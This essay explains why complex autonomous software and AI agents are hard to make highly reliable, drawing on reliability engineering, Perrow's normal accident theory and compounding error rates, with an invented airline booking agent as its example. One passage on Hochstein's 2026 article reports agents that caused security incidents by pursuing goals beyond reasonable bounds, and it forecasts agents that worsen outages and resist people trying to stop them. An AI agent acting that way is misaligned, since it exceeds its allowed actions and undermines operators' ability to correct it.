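# Why complex autonomous software is hard and expensive to make highly reliable

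## What reliability means for a system that acts on its own

In engineering, reliability is the degree to which a system keeps doing its job correctly over a stated period and under stated conditions. Engineers usually express it as a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of flight, per mile of driving or per task. Autonomous software acts without a person approving each step. It runs flight-control computers and driverless cars, and restarts failed servers in data centres. The newest kind is the AI agent, a program that chooses actions and carries them out through tools to complete a task. Agents today are usually built around a language model. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that divide a task, pass messages or check one another.

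The running example is a booking agent at an invented airline. It handles 1,000 customer requests a day by chat, looking up bookings, changing flights, cancelling tickets and paying refunds. This work resembles the simulated airline tasks that researchers use to test real agents.

### The parts of an agent

The language model is only one component of the system. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue for assessing the whole working system, including its data, tools, memory and human oversight. By this count the booking agent has seven parts, and any of them can have a defect.

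| Part | In the booking agent | A defect it might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the request and picks the next action | Confuses two similar fare classes |
| Instructions | The airline's text setting out the job and the rules | No rule for tickets that a customer paid for partly with a voucher |
| Memory | Notes on this conversation and earlier ones | A refund policy that changed last month |
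| Tools | Programs that search flights, alter bookings and pay refunds | Misreads the currency of a fare |
| Permissions | Limits on the records and payments within the agent's reach | Access to every passenger's file, where one would do |
| Coordinating program | Ordinary code that links model and tools, retries after a timeout and decides when to stop | A retry that pays the same refund twice |
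| Human supervisor | An employee who takes over hard cases and reviews a sample of the rest | Nobody on duty at night |

A better model would fix the first defect in the table and might work around one or two others, but it would not fix the double refund.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which everyday speech treats as much the same thing. They largely use the definitions that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out in 2004 in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A *fault* is a defect, such as a wrong line of code or a missing requirement. An *error* is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure. A *failure* occurs when the service that users receive departs from correct service.

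The missing voucher rule is a fault, and it can go unnoticed for months while customers pay by card. Then someone who paid $300 by card and $100 by voucher cancels a trip, and the agent calculates a cash refund of $400. That wrong number in the program's working state is an error, but it has done no harm yet. The refund tool can still stop it by comparing the amount with the original card payment and rejecting the refund. Without that check, the airline pays out $400, which is a failure.

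The agent's failure can then affect other systems. If the airline's accounting system receives a wrong entry, that entry is an external fault for the accounting system and may cause a new error there. Most of the faults that remain in large, complex software are what Avižienis and colleagues call "elusive", meaning that they become active only under complicated combinations of internal state and outside requests, which occur rarely and are hard to reproduce. Testing has presumably already caught many of the others.

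### Why software fails at a rate

Software can have a failure rate even though it does not wear out as a bearing does. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, acknowledge that a program taken by itself is "either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification", the written statement of what it must and must not do. The randomness comes from the program's inputs, which nobody can predict in detail and which occasionally trigger a fault.

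Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, turn this into a simple model. Let $p$ be the chance that a single input produces a failure, and suppose that it stays constant and that inputs are independent. After $n$ inputs the chance of at least one failure is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n \approx 1-e^{-np}.$$

If $K$ inputs arrive per hour, then $n = Kt$ after $t$ hours, and the program, like a machine part, has an hourly failure rate, which is about $Kp$. The faster inputs arrive, the smaller $p$ must be to keep that rate low. If a flight-control program reads ten inputs a second and its probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion, it needs a $p$ of about $2.8 \times 10^{-15}$, or roughly three failures in a million billion inputs.

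The failure rate therefore depends on both the program and its inputs. Suppose a strike grounds the airline's fleet and the airline gives vouchers to everyone affected. The booking agent's failure rate jumps the next month, even though its code hasn't changed. Butler and Finelli assume a constant $p$ for convenience, and they note that the analysis only gets harder without it.

Language models add a second source of chance, because the same request can lead to different actions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran every task five times and switched off the deliberate randomness in each model's choice of words where the model allowed it. Some variation can remain even then, from causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and the load on the provider's servers. So for an agent, $p$ has to average over both which request arrives and what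 the model happens to do with it.

### What a reliability claim has to state

Reliability is different from capability, which is how much a system can do. Pan and colleagues treat average accuracy on a benchmark as a measure of capability only. Two booking agents could each complete 90% of requests and still differ in reliability. If the first fails on every multi-city trip and nothing else, the airline can send those trips to its staff and trust the agent with the rest. If the second fails on a random tenth of requests, the airline can't predict which ones need staff, so the agent isn't fit to work alone. Rabanser and colleagues draw the same distinction, and in their tests, two years of increasingly capable models had brought only small gains in reliability.

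Safety is different again. In the 2004 vocabulary reliability is the continuity of correct service, while safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. A booking agent that crashes every afternoon is unreliable and fairly safe. One that faithfully obeys a careless instruction to send each passenger's full file to a partner hotel is reliable by the letter of its instructions, and harmful. (Whether to call that a failure depends on the definition. Avižienis and colleagues would, since they also count cases in which the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.)

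Saying only that an agent is "99.9% reliable" therefore means very little. Pan and colleagues ask that the number come with a definition of failure, an operating envelope and supporting evidence.

Reliability is hard to define for an agent because it is not always clear what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues would count it as a failure if an agent paid the right refund but skipped the identity check, because they count unacceptable processes as well as wrong outcomes. They count it as a success when an agent recognises that it lacks the information to proceed and hands the case to a person. That seems right, but an agent could then score 100% by handing over everything, so a reliability claim should also report the share of requests the agent finished itself. Even professional test-builders make mistakes in defining success. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks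 in a well-known customer-service benchmark because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. These errors included wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, so an agent could do a task properly and still be marked as failing.

The operating envelope is the set of conditions under which a reliability claim is meant to hold. For the booking agent, it would cover the languages customers write in, the kinds of ticket, the versions of the tools, and whether anyone is trying to trick the agent into a payout. A reliability figure measured in a quiet February with honest customers is weak evidence of how reliable the agent will be during the week of the strike.

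A count of failures has to be compared with how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 on which test vehicles from four driverless-car companies dropped out of autonomous mode on California roads. The companies rank differently by raw count than by events per mile. When someone changes an agent's model, instructions or tools, earlier results may no longer apply, and the affected parts need fresh tests.

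### Nines, and what they leave out

Engineers count high success rates in "nines". Three nines means 99.9%, and each further nine cuts failures tenfold. At 1,000 requests a day, the booking agent would fail on average once a day with three nines and once every ten days with four.

| Success rate | Failures per day | Failures per year | Chance of a day with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 3,650 | about 1 in 23,000 |
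| 99.9% | 1 | 365 | 37% |
| 99.999% | 0.01 (one every 100 days) | 3 or 4 | 99% |

The last column applies Butler and Finelli's formula with $n = 1{,}000$. An airline whose agent is 99% reliable would wait about 63 years for a day without a failure. Real failures tend to bunch, as in the voucher month, so there would be more days without a failure than the formula gives, and some days with a great many.

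The harm from ten failures a day depends on whether someone can catch them before they take effect. A programmer who uses an AI coding assistant can read its suggestion before running it, and Rabanser and colleagues credit this review for the wide adoption of such assistants despite their imperfect reliability. An autonomous agent's output is the final action, so a mistaken refund is paid before a person looks at it.

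Human reviewers also miss errors. HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, puts the typical chance that a plant operator fails to act correctly when called on at one in ten, even in a well-designed system, and the best achievable with exceptional care at one in a hundred. If a clerk who must approve every action of the 99% agent misses one in ten bad requests, the agent's ten daily failures fall to one. Without the clerk, the agent would have to be ten times more reliable to achieve the same result. This estimate is rough and probably overstates the clerk's accuracy, because the clerk has no alarm to respond to and must spot ten bad requests among a thousand.

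Nines also treat all failures alike. Rabanser and colleagues found that in the airline tasks wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model they tested, while severe violations, a class in which they include unauthorised exposure of personal data, were rare. A common way to combine the two considerations is to multiply them:

$$\text{risk} \approx \text{probability of a violation} \times \text{average severity when one occurs}.$$

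Suppose the booking agent has a 99.9% success rate and so fails 365 times a year. Suppose also, using made-up costs, that 364 of those failures are wrong refunds that cost the airline $100 each, and one is a leaked passport that costs $50,000 in fines, notices and compensation. The leak costs more than all the wrong refunds combined, which total $36,400. If the airline halves the number of wrong refunds, its success rate rises to about 99.95%, but its losses fall by only about a fifth.

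The difference between a wrong refund and a leaked passport number is greater than their monetary costs suggest, because the airline can correct the refund when the accounts come in but can't undo the leak. Avižienis and colleagues call a failure minor when its harm is similar in size to the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic when the harm is orders of magnitude greater or beyond comparison. They call a system "fail-safe" if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. Cutting off the booking agent's access to passport files would bring it much closer to being fail-safe but barely change its reliability as counted in nines.

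### Targets in aviation and industrial control

Older industries based their reliability targets on the severity of failures from the start. For large passenger aircraft in the United States, the federal aviation regulator's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (FAA, 2024), sets a permitted frequency for each class of failure.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Permitted average rate per flight hour |
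|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They put severe accidents at roughly one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of one in ten million for all such causes together. Checking every hazard against a joint limit proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, or one in a billion. The FAA has kept the number because experience in service has been acceptable, but it warns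 that such values are not accident-rate goals. Meeting the number is also not enough. As a rule, no single failure may lead to catastrophe, however improbable it seems, and a failure that experience shows can happen cannot be dismissed because of a good calculation.

Industrial control has a similar scale. HSE does not let the owner of a control system with no safety role claim a failure rate lower than one in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. For the most dependable protective systems in continuous use, the lowest rate anyone may claim is one dangerous failure in a billion hours. The international standard IEC 61508 divides the range between those figures into four "safety integrity levels", each ten times stricter than the last.

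Comparing the booking agent against these scales requires converting requests into hours. A thousand requests a day is about 42 an hour, so even at 99.999% reliability the agent fails about once every 2,400 hours. Butler and Finelli class failure rates between one in a thousand and one in ten million per hour as moderate reliability, and reserve "ultrareliability" for rates below that. The agent is therefore near the least reliable end of the moderate range, and fails about forty times as often as the best rate HSE accepts for an ordinary controller.

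The comparison is a little unfair, since most of the agent's failures are small and an airline doesn't need Concorde's standard of reliability for refunds. The passport leak is more serious. If the airline judged a leak to be as grave as what the FAA calls a major failure, it could tolerate one about every eleven years, or one in roughly four million requests. An agent that leaks once a year does so eleven times too often, and a trial of a few thousand conversations would be far too short to distinguish it from an agent that meets the target.

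## What complexity is and whether it predicts failure

An engineer who had to cut the booking agent's passport leaks to one every eleven years would probably start by asking how complicated the agent is. Engineers widely believe that complicated systems fail more often, and they are mostly right. But they use "complexity" to mean several different things, some of which predict failure better than others.

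### Size, states and interactions

NASA (2009), in a study of the software aboard its spacecraft, defined complexity as how hard something is to understand or verify. This depends partly on the observer, since an engineer trained in control theory can understand a steering program that baffles a colleague without that training. The definition is sensible, but nobody can measure this difficulty from the program alone, so researchers count other things instead.

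Size is the easiest thing to count, usually in lines of code. Another common measure is *cyclomatic complexity*, which for a simple program is the number of decisions plus one. A refund routine that makes three yes-or-no checks in a row scores four. NASA warns against treating size as complexity, since short programs can be very complex and long ones very simple.

A program's *states* are the combinations of values its data can take, and their number grows much faster than the program does. If ten yes-or-no facts matter to a booking, such as whether the customer paid by voucher or whether a child is travelling, there are 1,024 combinations. With twenty, there are over a million. At 1,000 requests a day, the booking agent would take almost three years to encounter them all, even if none repeated.

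Interactions also outrun the number of parts. Among $n$ parts there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so the booking agent's seven parts make 21 pairs. If the airline splits the tools into separate programs for searching, rebooking and refunding, the agent has nine parts and 36 pairs. Some faults need three or more parts to come together, and the number of possible groups of two or more parts goes from 120 to 502.

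These figures are upper limits. If every other part exchanges data only with the coordinating program, nine parts have eight direct links. NASA observes that a large system with well-separated modules can be easier to understand than a small one whose modules pass everything to each other. But limiting direct links does not remove indirect effects, since a wrong amount from the model can still reach the refund tool through the coordinating program.

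### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow was more interested in whether people could understand a system's interactions in time than in how many there were. He classified systems along two dimensions. In a system with *interactive complexity*, parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or immediately understand. In a system with *tight coupling*, a disturbance in one part spreads quickly to others, with little slack to stop it.

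| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams | Nuclear plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines | Universities, research firms |

Perrow thought that the combination of complex interactions and tight coupling made some accidents inevitable, and called these "normal accidents" or "system accidents". "Normal" refers to the structure of the system, and such accidents may be very rare. A university has complex interactions without tight coupling. Its parts often interact unexpectedly, but it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision. A dam has tight coupling without complex interactions. When it is failing, its operators can easily understand what is happening but have no similar chance to recover.

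Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. In the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow traces it to four failures, one of them in a newly installed safety device. The other three had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, and over half the core melted.

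The booking agent is tightly coupled where it pays refunds, because the money leaves immediately. If the refund tool held every payment until the next morning, the agent would have the same parts and make the same mistakes, but an employee could catch some of them. Counting parts or lines of code therefore doesn't measure coupling.

### Essential and accidental complexity

The computer scientist Fred Brooks thought that even a better designer could not avoid most of this complexity. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) separates *essential* difficulties, which are inherent in what the software has to do, from *accidental* ones, which come from the way people currently produce it. For the booking agent, the airline's fare rules are an essential difficulty, while having two refund programs that do the same job in incompatible formats is an accidental one.

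Brooks argued that a program's essential complexity in most cases grows faster than its size, because software repeats so little. A tall building repeats the same floor many times, but when programmers notice two similar pieces of code, they merge them into one, so a larger program has more distinct parts. Much of the complexity is also arbitrary, because the program has to fit rules and interfaces that different people designed for their own purposes.

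Brooks also pointed out that removing every accidental difficulty cannot make programmers ten times as productive unless those difficulties take up more than nine-tenths of all the effort. He doubted that they took up nearly that much.

NASA's engineers were more hopeful, and aimed most of their recommendations at "incidental complexity", their term for Brooks's accidental complexity. But they also described how complexity that seems to disappear can instead move to the operators. When a project leaves a defect in flight software because operators on the ground can work around it, they have to keep doing so for the rest of the mission. Similarly, if an airline never teaches its agent about vouchers, the agent is simpler, but the staff have to handle every voucher case.

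### The argument that complexity brings failure

The case for expecting more failures from more complex systems has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The more parts and interactions a system has, the more faults it contains.
2. Some of those faults cause failures.
3. People cannot foresee or find all the faults before the system goes into use.
4. Therefore the risk of failure rises with complexity, and so does the cost of keeping it down.

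Brooks gave a short version of this argument, blaming the unreliability of software on the difficulty of listing all its possible states. The argument also has to assume that other things stay equal, since a team might build a system twice as large but take three times as much care over it. The most serious objections concern cases where other things did not stay equal.

### Do larger programs have more faults?

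NASA estimates that an exceptionally good development process leaves about one defect in every 10,000 lines of code. At that rate, a program of a million lines would go into space with about 100 defects, and the number would grow in proportion to the code. Spacecraft software grew from 30 lines on the Mariner 6 probe in 1969 to 545,000 on the Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter in 2005, although several NASA centres saw no such trend in their own missions.

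But defect density can vary a lot. NASA's report also reproduces an example from a 1992 study in which two defects per thousand lines remained after testing. That is twenty times the density of the best process, so a careful team could write twenty times as much code as a careless one with the same number of defects.

Line counts are a crude measure of complexity, and researchers have spent decades looking for a better one. Many modern programs consist of units called classes, and one alternative is to count how many other classes each class depends on. Such counts correlate with faults, but classes with many connections also tend to be long. El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, argued that earlier studies had overlooked the effect of length. Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021), in *Does class size matter?*,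 recount that in the 1999 paper's telecommunications data, which covered 174 classes, most of the measures were no longer associated with faults once the analysis took class size into account.

Cyclomatic complexity has a similar problem. *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) reports about one decision for every four executable lines in a long-established software library, a relationship so regular that the number of decisions and the number of lines were almost interchangeable as measures. The study also found no support in that library for the usual links between software measures and defects. This is some evidence against the first premise, at least for old code in which users have had years to find the faults.

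These measures also leave out the written instructions that much of an agent's behaviour depends on. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 measures on 118 components from 18 open-source projects built around language models. After controlling for code size, only ten measures were significantly associated with the projects' records of later repairs and other maintenance.

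| What the researchers counted | Correlation with maintenance, after allowing for size |
|---|---|
| Separate stores of memory or history | 0.40 |
| Places where the code calls a language model | 0.38 |
| Share of written instructions that are conditional ("if", "when", "unless") | 0.27 |
| Cyclomatic complexity of the code | 0.06 |

Anyone who screens 52 measures can expect a few to do well by luck. The evidence for the top two is more persuasive because they did about as well when Xu and colleagues tried them on 20 components from six other projects. Even so, a correlation of 0.40 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Repairs are also an imperfect measure of failures, since a popular component may get more repairs because more people use it and report its problems.

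Most complexity measures add little once size is known, but this probably doesn't refute the first premise or mean that complexity matters less than engineers think, since a longer program generally has more parts. The results count against elaborate measures much more than against the idea that bigger programs contain more faults. Controlling for size can also hide a real effect. If extra connections force programmers to write more code, and the extra code contains the extra faults, then the connections are a cause of the faults, but a comparison between classes of equal length will not show it. Tahir and colleagues looked for this kind of indirect effect in 23 systems and found it consistently for only one of seven measures, the number of other classes to which a class is connected. For the other six, the results varied from system to system.

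### From faults to failures

A count of faults is not enough to predict how often software will fail, because inputs reach some faults far more often than others. If the airline adds a rule for passengers travelling with falcons, a fault in that rule might cause two failures a year, while a fault in how the agent reads dates could cause hundreds a day. NASA also warns against ignoring minor failures, because they sometimes combine, as they did to end the Mars Global Surveyor mission.

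Some extra parts make failures rarer. The check that stops the booking agent from refunding more than a customer paid by card adds a part and a few interactions, but it improves the agent. Safeguards also have faults of their own, however. NASA found that software for detecting and responding to malfunctions was among the hardest to specify, design and test. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. An added part can therefore raise or lower the risk, and the number of parts alone doesn't show which.

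The premise that people cannot find every fault is the hardest of the three to dispute. NASA considers exhaustive testing infeasible for most modern flight software because the software has too many states and transitions. The designers of Three Mile Island had not conceived of the reaction between zirconium and water that occurred there.

But people can guard against a failure without foreseeing its cause. For example, the airline can cap refunds at $500 without knowing what might cause a wrong one. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing every way the ship might sink. They think Perrow was too pessimistic because he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. Other remedies, such as removing a hazard or loosening the coupling, often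 make a system simpler.

This weakens the conclusion about risk more than the one about cost. NASA found that as flight software grows, the effort needed to test it often grows faster. A team can limit the risk of a more complex system, but it has to pay for the extra work.

### Organisations with good safety records

A group of researchers in the 1980s and 1990s thought that good organisations could run dangerous, complex systems with very few accidents. They studied organisations that ran systems such as air traffic control, aircraft carriers and electricity grids, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. They credited the low accident rates to shared safety goals, constant training, learning from near misses, and backup people and equipment.

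Dulac and colleagues reply that these organisations were neither very complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how sectors affect each other, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. The high-reliability researchers themselves wrote that people in these organisations knew almost everything technical about what they were doing, which suggests that the organisations were not interactively complex.

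A good safety record can also owe a lot to luck. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used formerly classified archives to study American nuclear weapons, which had an excellent public safety record, and found a series of close calls. He compared the two theories against these incidents and judged that Perrow's explained them better. He also expected trouble because people in large organisations have their own interests and limited understanding, so they may draw the wrong lesson from an accident or never learn from it at all.

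High-reliability research shows that organisations can reduce accidents a great deal, partly by loosening the coupling that Perrow worried about. It provides much weaker evidence that they can do so while a system remains both tightly coupled and poorly understood.

### Whether anyone can test Perrow's theory

That reply to the high-reliability researchers is a little too convenient. If critics can reclassify every safe system as loosely coupled, no safe system will ever count against the theory. Silvast and Kelman (2013), in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?*, conclude that the theory does not appear to be falsifiable. A long period without an accident never rules out a later one, and an analyst can often draw a system's boundaries so that an event either counts or doesn't count as a normal accident. They would still teach the theory to designers, who they think don't take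 its warning seriously enough.

The claim that an accident is inevitable is also weaker than it sounds, because it doesn't include the accident rate, which a regulator needs to know. By Butler and Finelli's formula, any fixed hourly chance of disaster, however small, makes a disaster almost certain eventually. But at one disaster per billion flight hours, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would have one every hundred years on average.

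A comparative version of the theory is easier to test. It predicts that among similar plants, those with more complex interactions and tighter coupling will have more accidents. Perrow cited Wolf and Berniker, who measured both properties in petrochemical plants and found support for the theory. He also acknowledged contrary evidence from the arrival of the year 2000, when many computers failed because older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, but the failures stayed isolated. He concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought.

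Even if normal accident theory is right, it may not explain many accidents. Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that it covers only a very small category of them, uses poorly defined concepts and is of little use for policy. Perrow largely agrees that the category is small. The encyclopedia entry attributes the Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and Exxon Valdez disasters to large, avoidable mistakes and counts none of them as a true system accident.

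### Why airliners became safer

Airliners are the most obvious counterexample to a simple link between complexity and failure. Civil aircraft software grew exponentially over about thirty years, according to figures NASA cites, yet flying became much safer. Perrow accepts that the accident rate fell and describes commercial air travel as about as safe as anything risky can be.

Perrow's explanation is that aviation became simpler and more loosely coupled in the places that mattered most. Jet engines have less complex interactions than the piston engines they replaced, and separation rules and narrow air routes gave controllers more time to deal with mistakes. This is plausible, but it means that total complexity was a poor guide to safety. Designers also had to follow the FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures. So other things did not stay equal, because aviation worked for decades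 to change them. The record therefore refutes the claim that more complex systems must fail more often. It doesn't show whether the same airliners would have been safer still with less software, or whether some of that software made them safer.

### Ashby's law

There is a theoretical reason to expect some added complexity to help. The British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby showed in the 1950s that a controller needs enough different responses to handle the different disturbances it faces. If a controller has $R$ possible responses to $D$ possible disturbances, and no response gives the same outcome for two different disturbances, there will be at least $D/R$ different outcomes. For example, if an airline faces twelve kinds of disruption that each need a different remedy, an agent with four remedies can fix at most four of them. It will mishandle the other eight or have to pass them to staff.

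Making an agent as simple as possible is therefore a mistake if it has a varied job. The missing voucher rule, for example, is a fault caused by having too little in the system. Ashby's law explains why some complexity is essential, in Brooks's terms, but it doesn't justify accidental complexity such as two incompatible refund programs, which don't let the agent handle any more cases than one would.

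*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) applies the law to AI agents that repair failing computer systems. Boris Tane, who founded a company on the idea, proposes that agents respond first when something breaks and call a person only for problems they cannot solve. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, considers agents the most complex software people have ever built, and thinks this complexity could let them handle so many different problems. It also makes their behaviour harder to predict. Hochstein points to the agents that caused security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by pursuing their goals in ways that no reasonable colleague would.

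Hochstein expects agents to fix many ordinary problems, but worries that when they face an unusual one they will try several repairs, make matters worse, and leave people to untangle both the original problem and the agents' changes. People might even have to fight the agents while they keep trying. This is a forecast, with no failure rates to support it. Tane's plan would avoid the worst of these outcomes if agents reliably called for help in time. But an agent would have to recognise that a problem was beyond it before acting, and it is most likely to get that wrong when the problem is unlike anything it has seen.

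## How small error rates add up over a long task

An agent can also fail at a familiar job because the job is long. Suppose the strike strands a family halfway through a three-city trip, and the booking agent needs thirty steps to sort it out, from finding the booking to moving each passenger and refunding part of the fare. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it gets the whole job right only 74% of the time.

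### The compounding formula

Let $p$ be the chance of getting one step right, and suppose that a single wrong step spoils the task. The chance of getting all $n$ steps right is then $p^n$. To find the length at which the agent is as likely to fail as to succeed, set $p^n = 0.5$ and take logarithms:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}.$$

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps. Cutting the error rate tenfold lets the agent take on tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

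| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

Butler and Finelli's formula used the same arithmetic to give the chance of a day without a failure. In that case, a mistake with one customer didn't affect the other 999 requests, but here a single mistake makes the whole task fail. To finish the family's thirty steps correctly 99% of the time, the agent could make only about one error in 3,000 steps.

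Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 98% to 99% doubles the length of task it has an even chance of completing, from 34 steps to 69. They argue that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

The formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, that errors are independent, and that the agent never recovers from one. Unequal steps change the overall success rate only slightly. If 29 of the family's 30 steps were certain to succeed and the last had a 70% chance, the average would still be 99% per step, and the agent would finish the job 70% of the time instead of 74%. But the airline could then fix the whole problem by giving that one step to an employee.

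The more important assumption behind $p^n$ is that errors are independent. When errors cluster, the formula is too pessimistic. For example, an agent that misreads one request in a hundred and gets every step of that task wrong, but otherwise makes no mistakes, also averages 99% accuracy per step. Yet it completes 99% of its tasks, however long they are.

### Models that see their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model already had the plan and all the knowledge it needed, so it could fail only in carrying out the plan.

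All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had the correct total in fewer than half its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would have taken 69 turns to fall below half.

Part of the decline came from the growing length of the conversation. To separate this from other causes, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain wrong answers at a chosen rate, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models made more new mistakes when the record showed more earlier ones. Very large models handled a long, error-free record almost perfectly but still got worse when the record contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suspect this is because models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a string of mistakes may be another mistake.

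Under the strict formula, one error spoils the whole task, so later errors shouldn't matter. They do matter when each error does its own damage, as it would if the agent rebooked 200 stranded passengers one after another in a single session. They also matter if the agent might have recovered without them.

"Thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Removing the earlier turns also helped the other models. The leading models now reason before answering, so the problem has probably shrunk. However, Sinha and colleagues also found it in more realistic tests of agents.

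They then measured how many additions a model could chain in one turn while still getting the total right 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, those results would correspond to about one error per 10,000, 1,900 and 540 steps, respectively. Taking a majority vote among several attempts lengthened the runs only slightly. These models are from 2025. Adding numbers from a list is much simpler than rebooking a family, where the agent must also decide which steps to take.

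### Ord's half-life

Most real tasks have no obvious number of steps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Agents attempt a suite of about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and METR fits a curve showing how their success rate falls as the tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's *50% time horizon* as the task length at which that curve predicts success half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

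Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a single number could describe most of this curve. In Ord's model the hazard rate, the chance of failing at a given point after succeeding up to then, is the same in every minute of human working time. This is the compounding formula with minutes in place of steps. If $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

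$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}},$$

so the agent has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also gives the horizon for any other success rate $q$:

$$T_q = T_{50} \times \frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}.$$

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. When Ord wrote, the best agent on METR's tasks used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Its 80% horizon was thus about a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is close to a third given the noise in the data. Ord also estimated that, with horizons doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon.

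Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did not fit the pattern. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then imply about 6% at twelve hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. People may have been better at repairing their errors, or the group may have mixed strong and weak performers, with the strong ones supplying most of the successes on long tasks.

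### A hazard that falls

In early 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted the same results with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers use when the hazard changes over time. It adds a shape parameter, $k$:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}.$$

When $k = 1$, the hazard is constant and the curve matches Ord's. The hazard rises over time if $k$ is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls if $k$ is below 1. At $k = 0.6$, it drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed task length doubles.

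Hamilton estimated a shape parameter of about 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading AI models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate because every model's shape parameter was below 1 by a statistically significant margin. Ord did not treat a better fit as decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Ord took 0.6 as typical of AI agents.

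A falling hazard sounds like good news, and for very long tasks it is. But for the same 50% horizon it means that more of the failures happen on short tasks. Consider an agent with a ten-hour 50% horizon:

| Success rate required | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
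| 99% | about 9 minutes | about half a minute |

For the 99% row, constant hazard gives 600 minutes × 0.0145, or about 8.7 minutes. With shape 0.6, the factor falls to $0.0145^{1/0.6}$, or about 0.00086, which gives about half a minute. On a forty-hour task, however, the agent is more likely to succeed with shape 0.6 (20%) than under constant hazard (6%).

I would not follow the curve all the way down, and neither should the airline.

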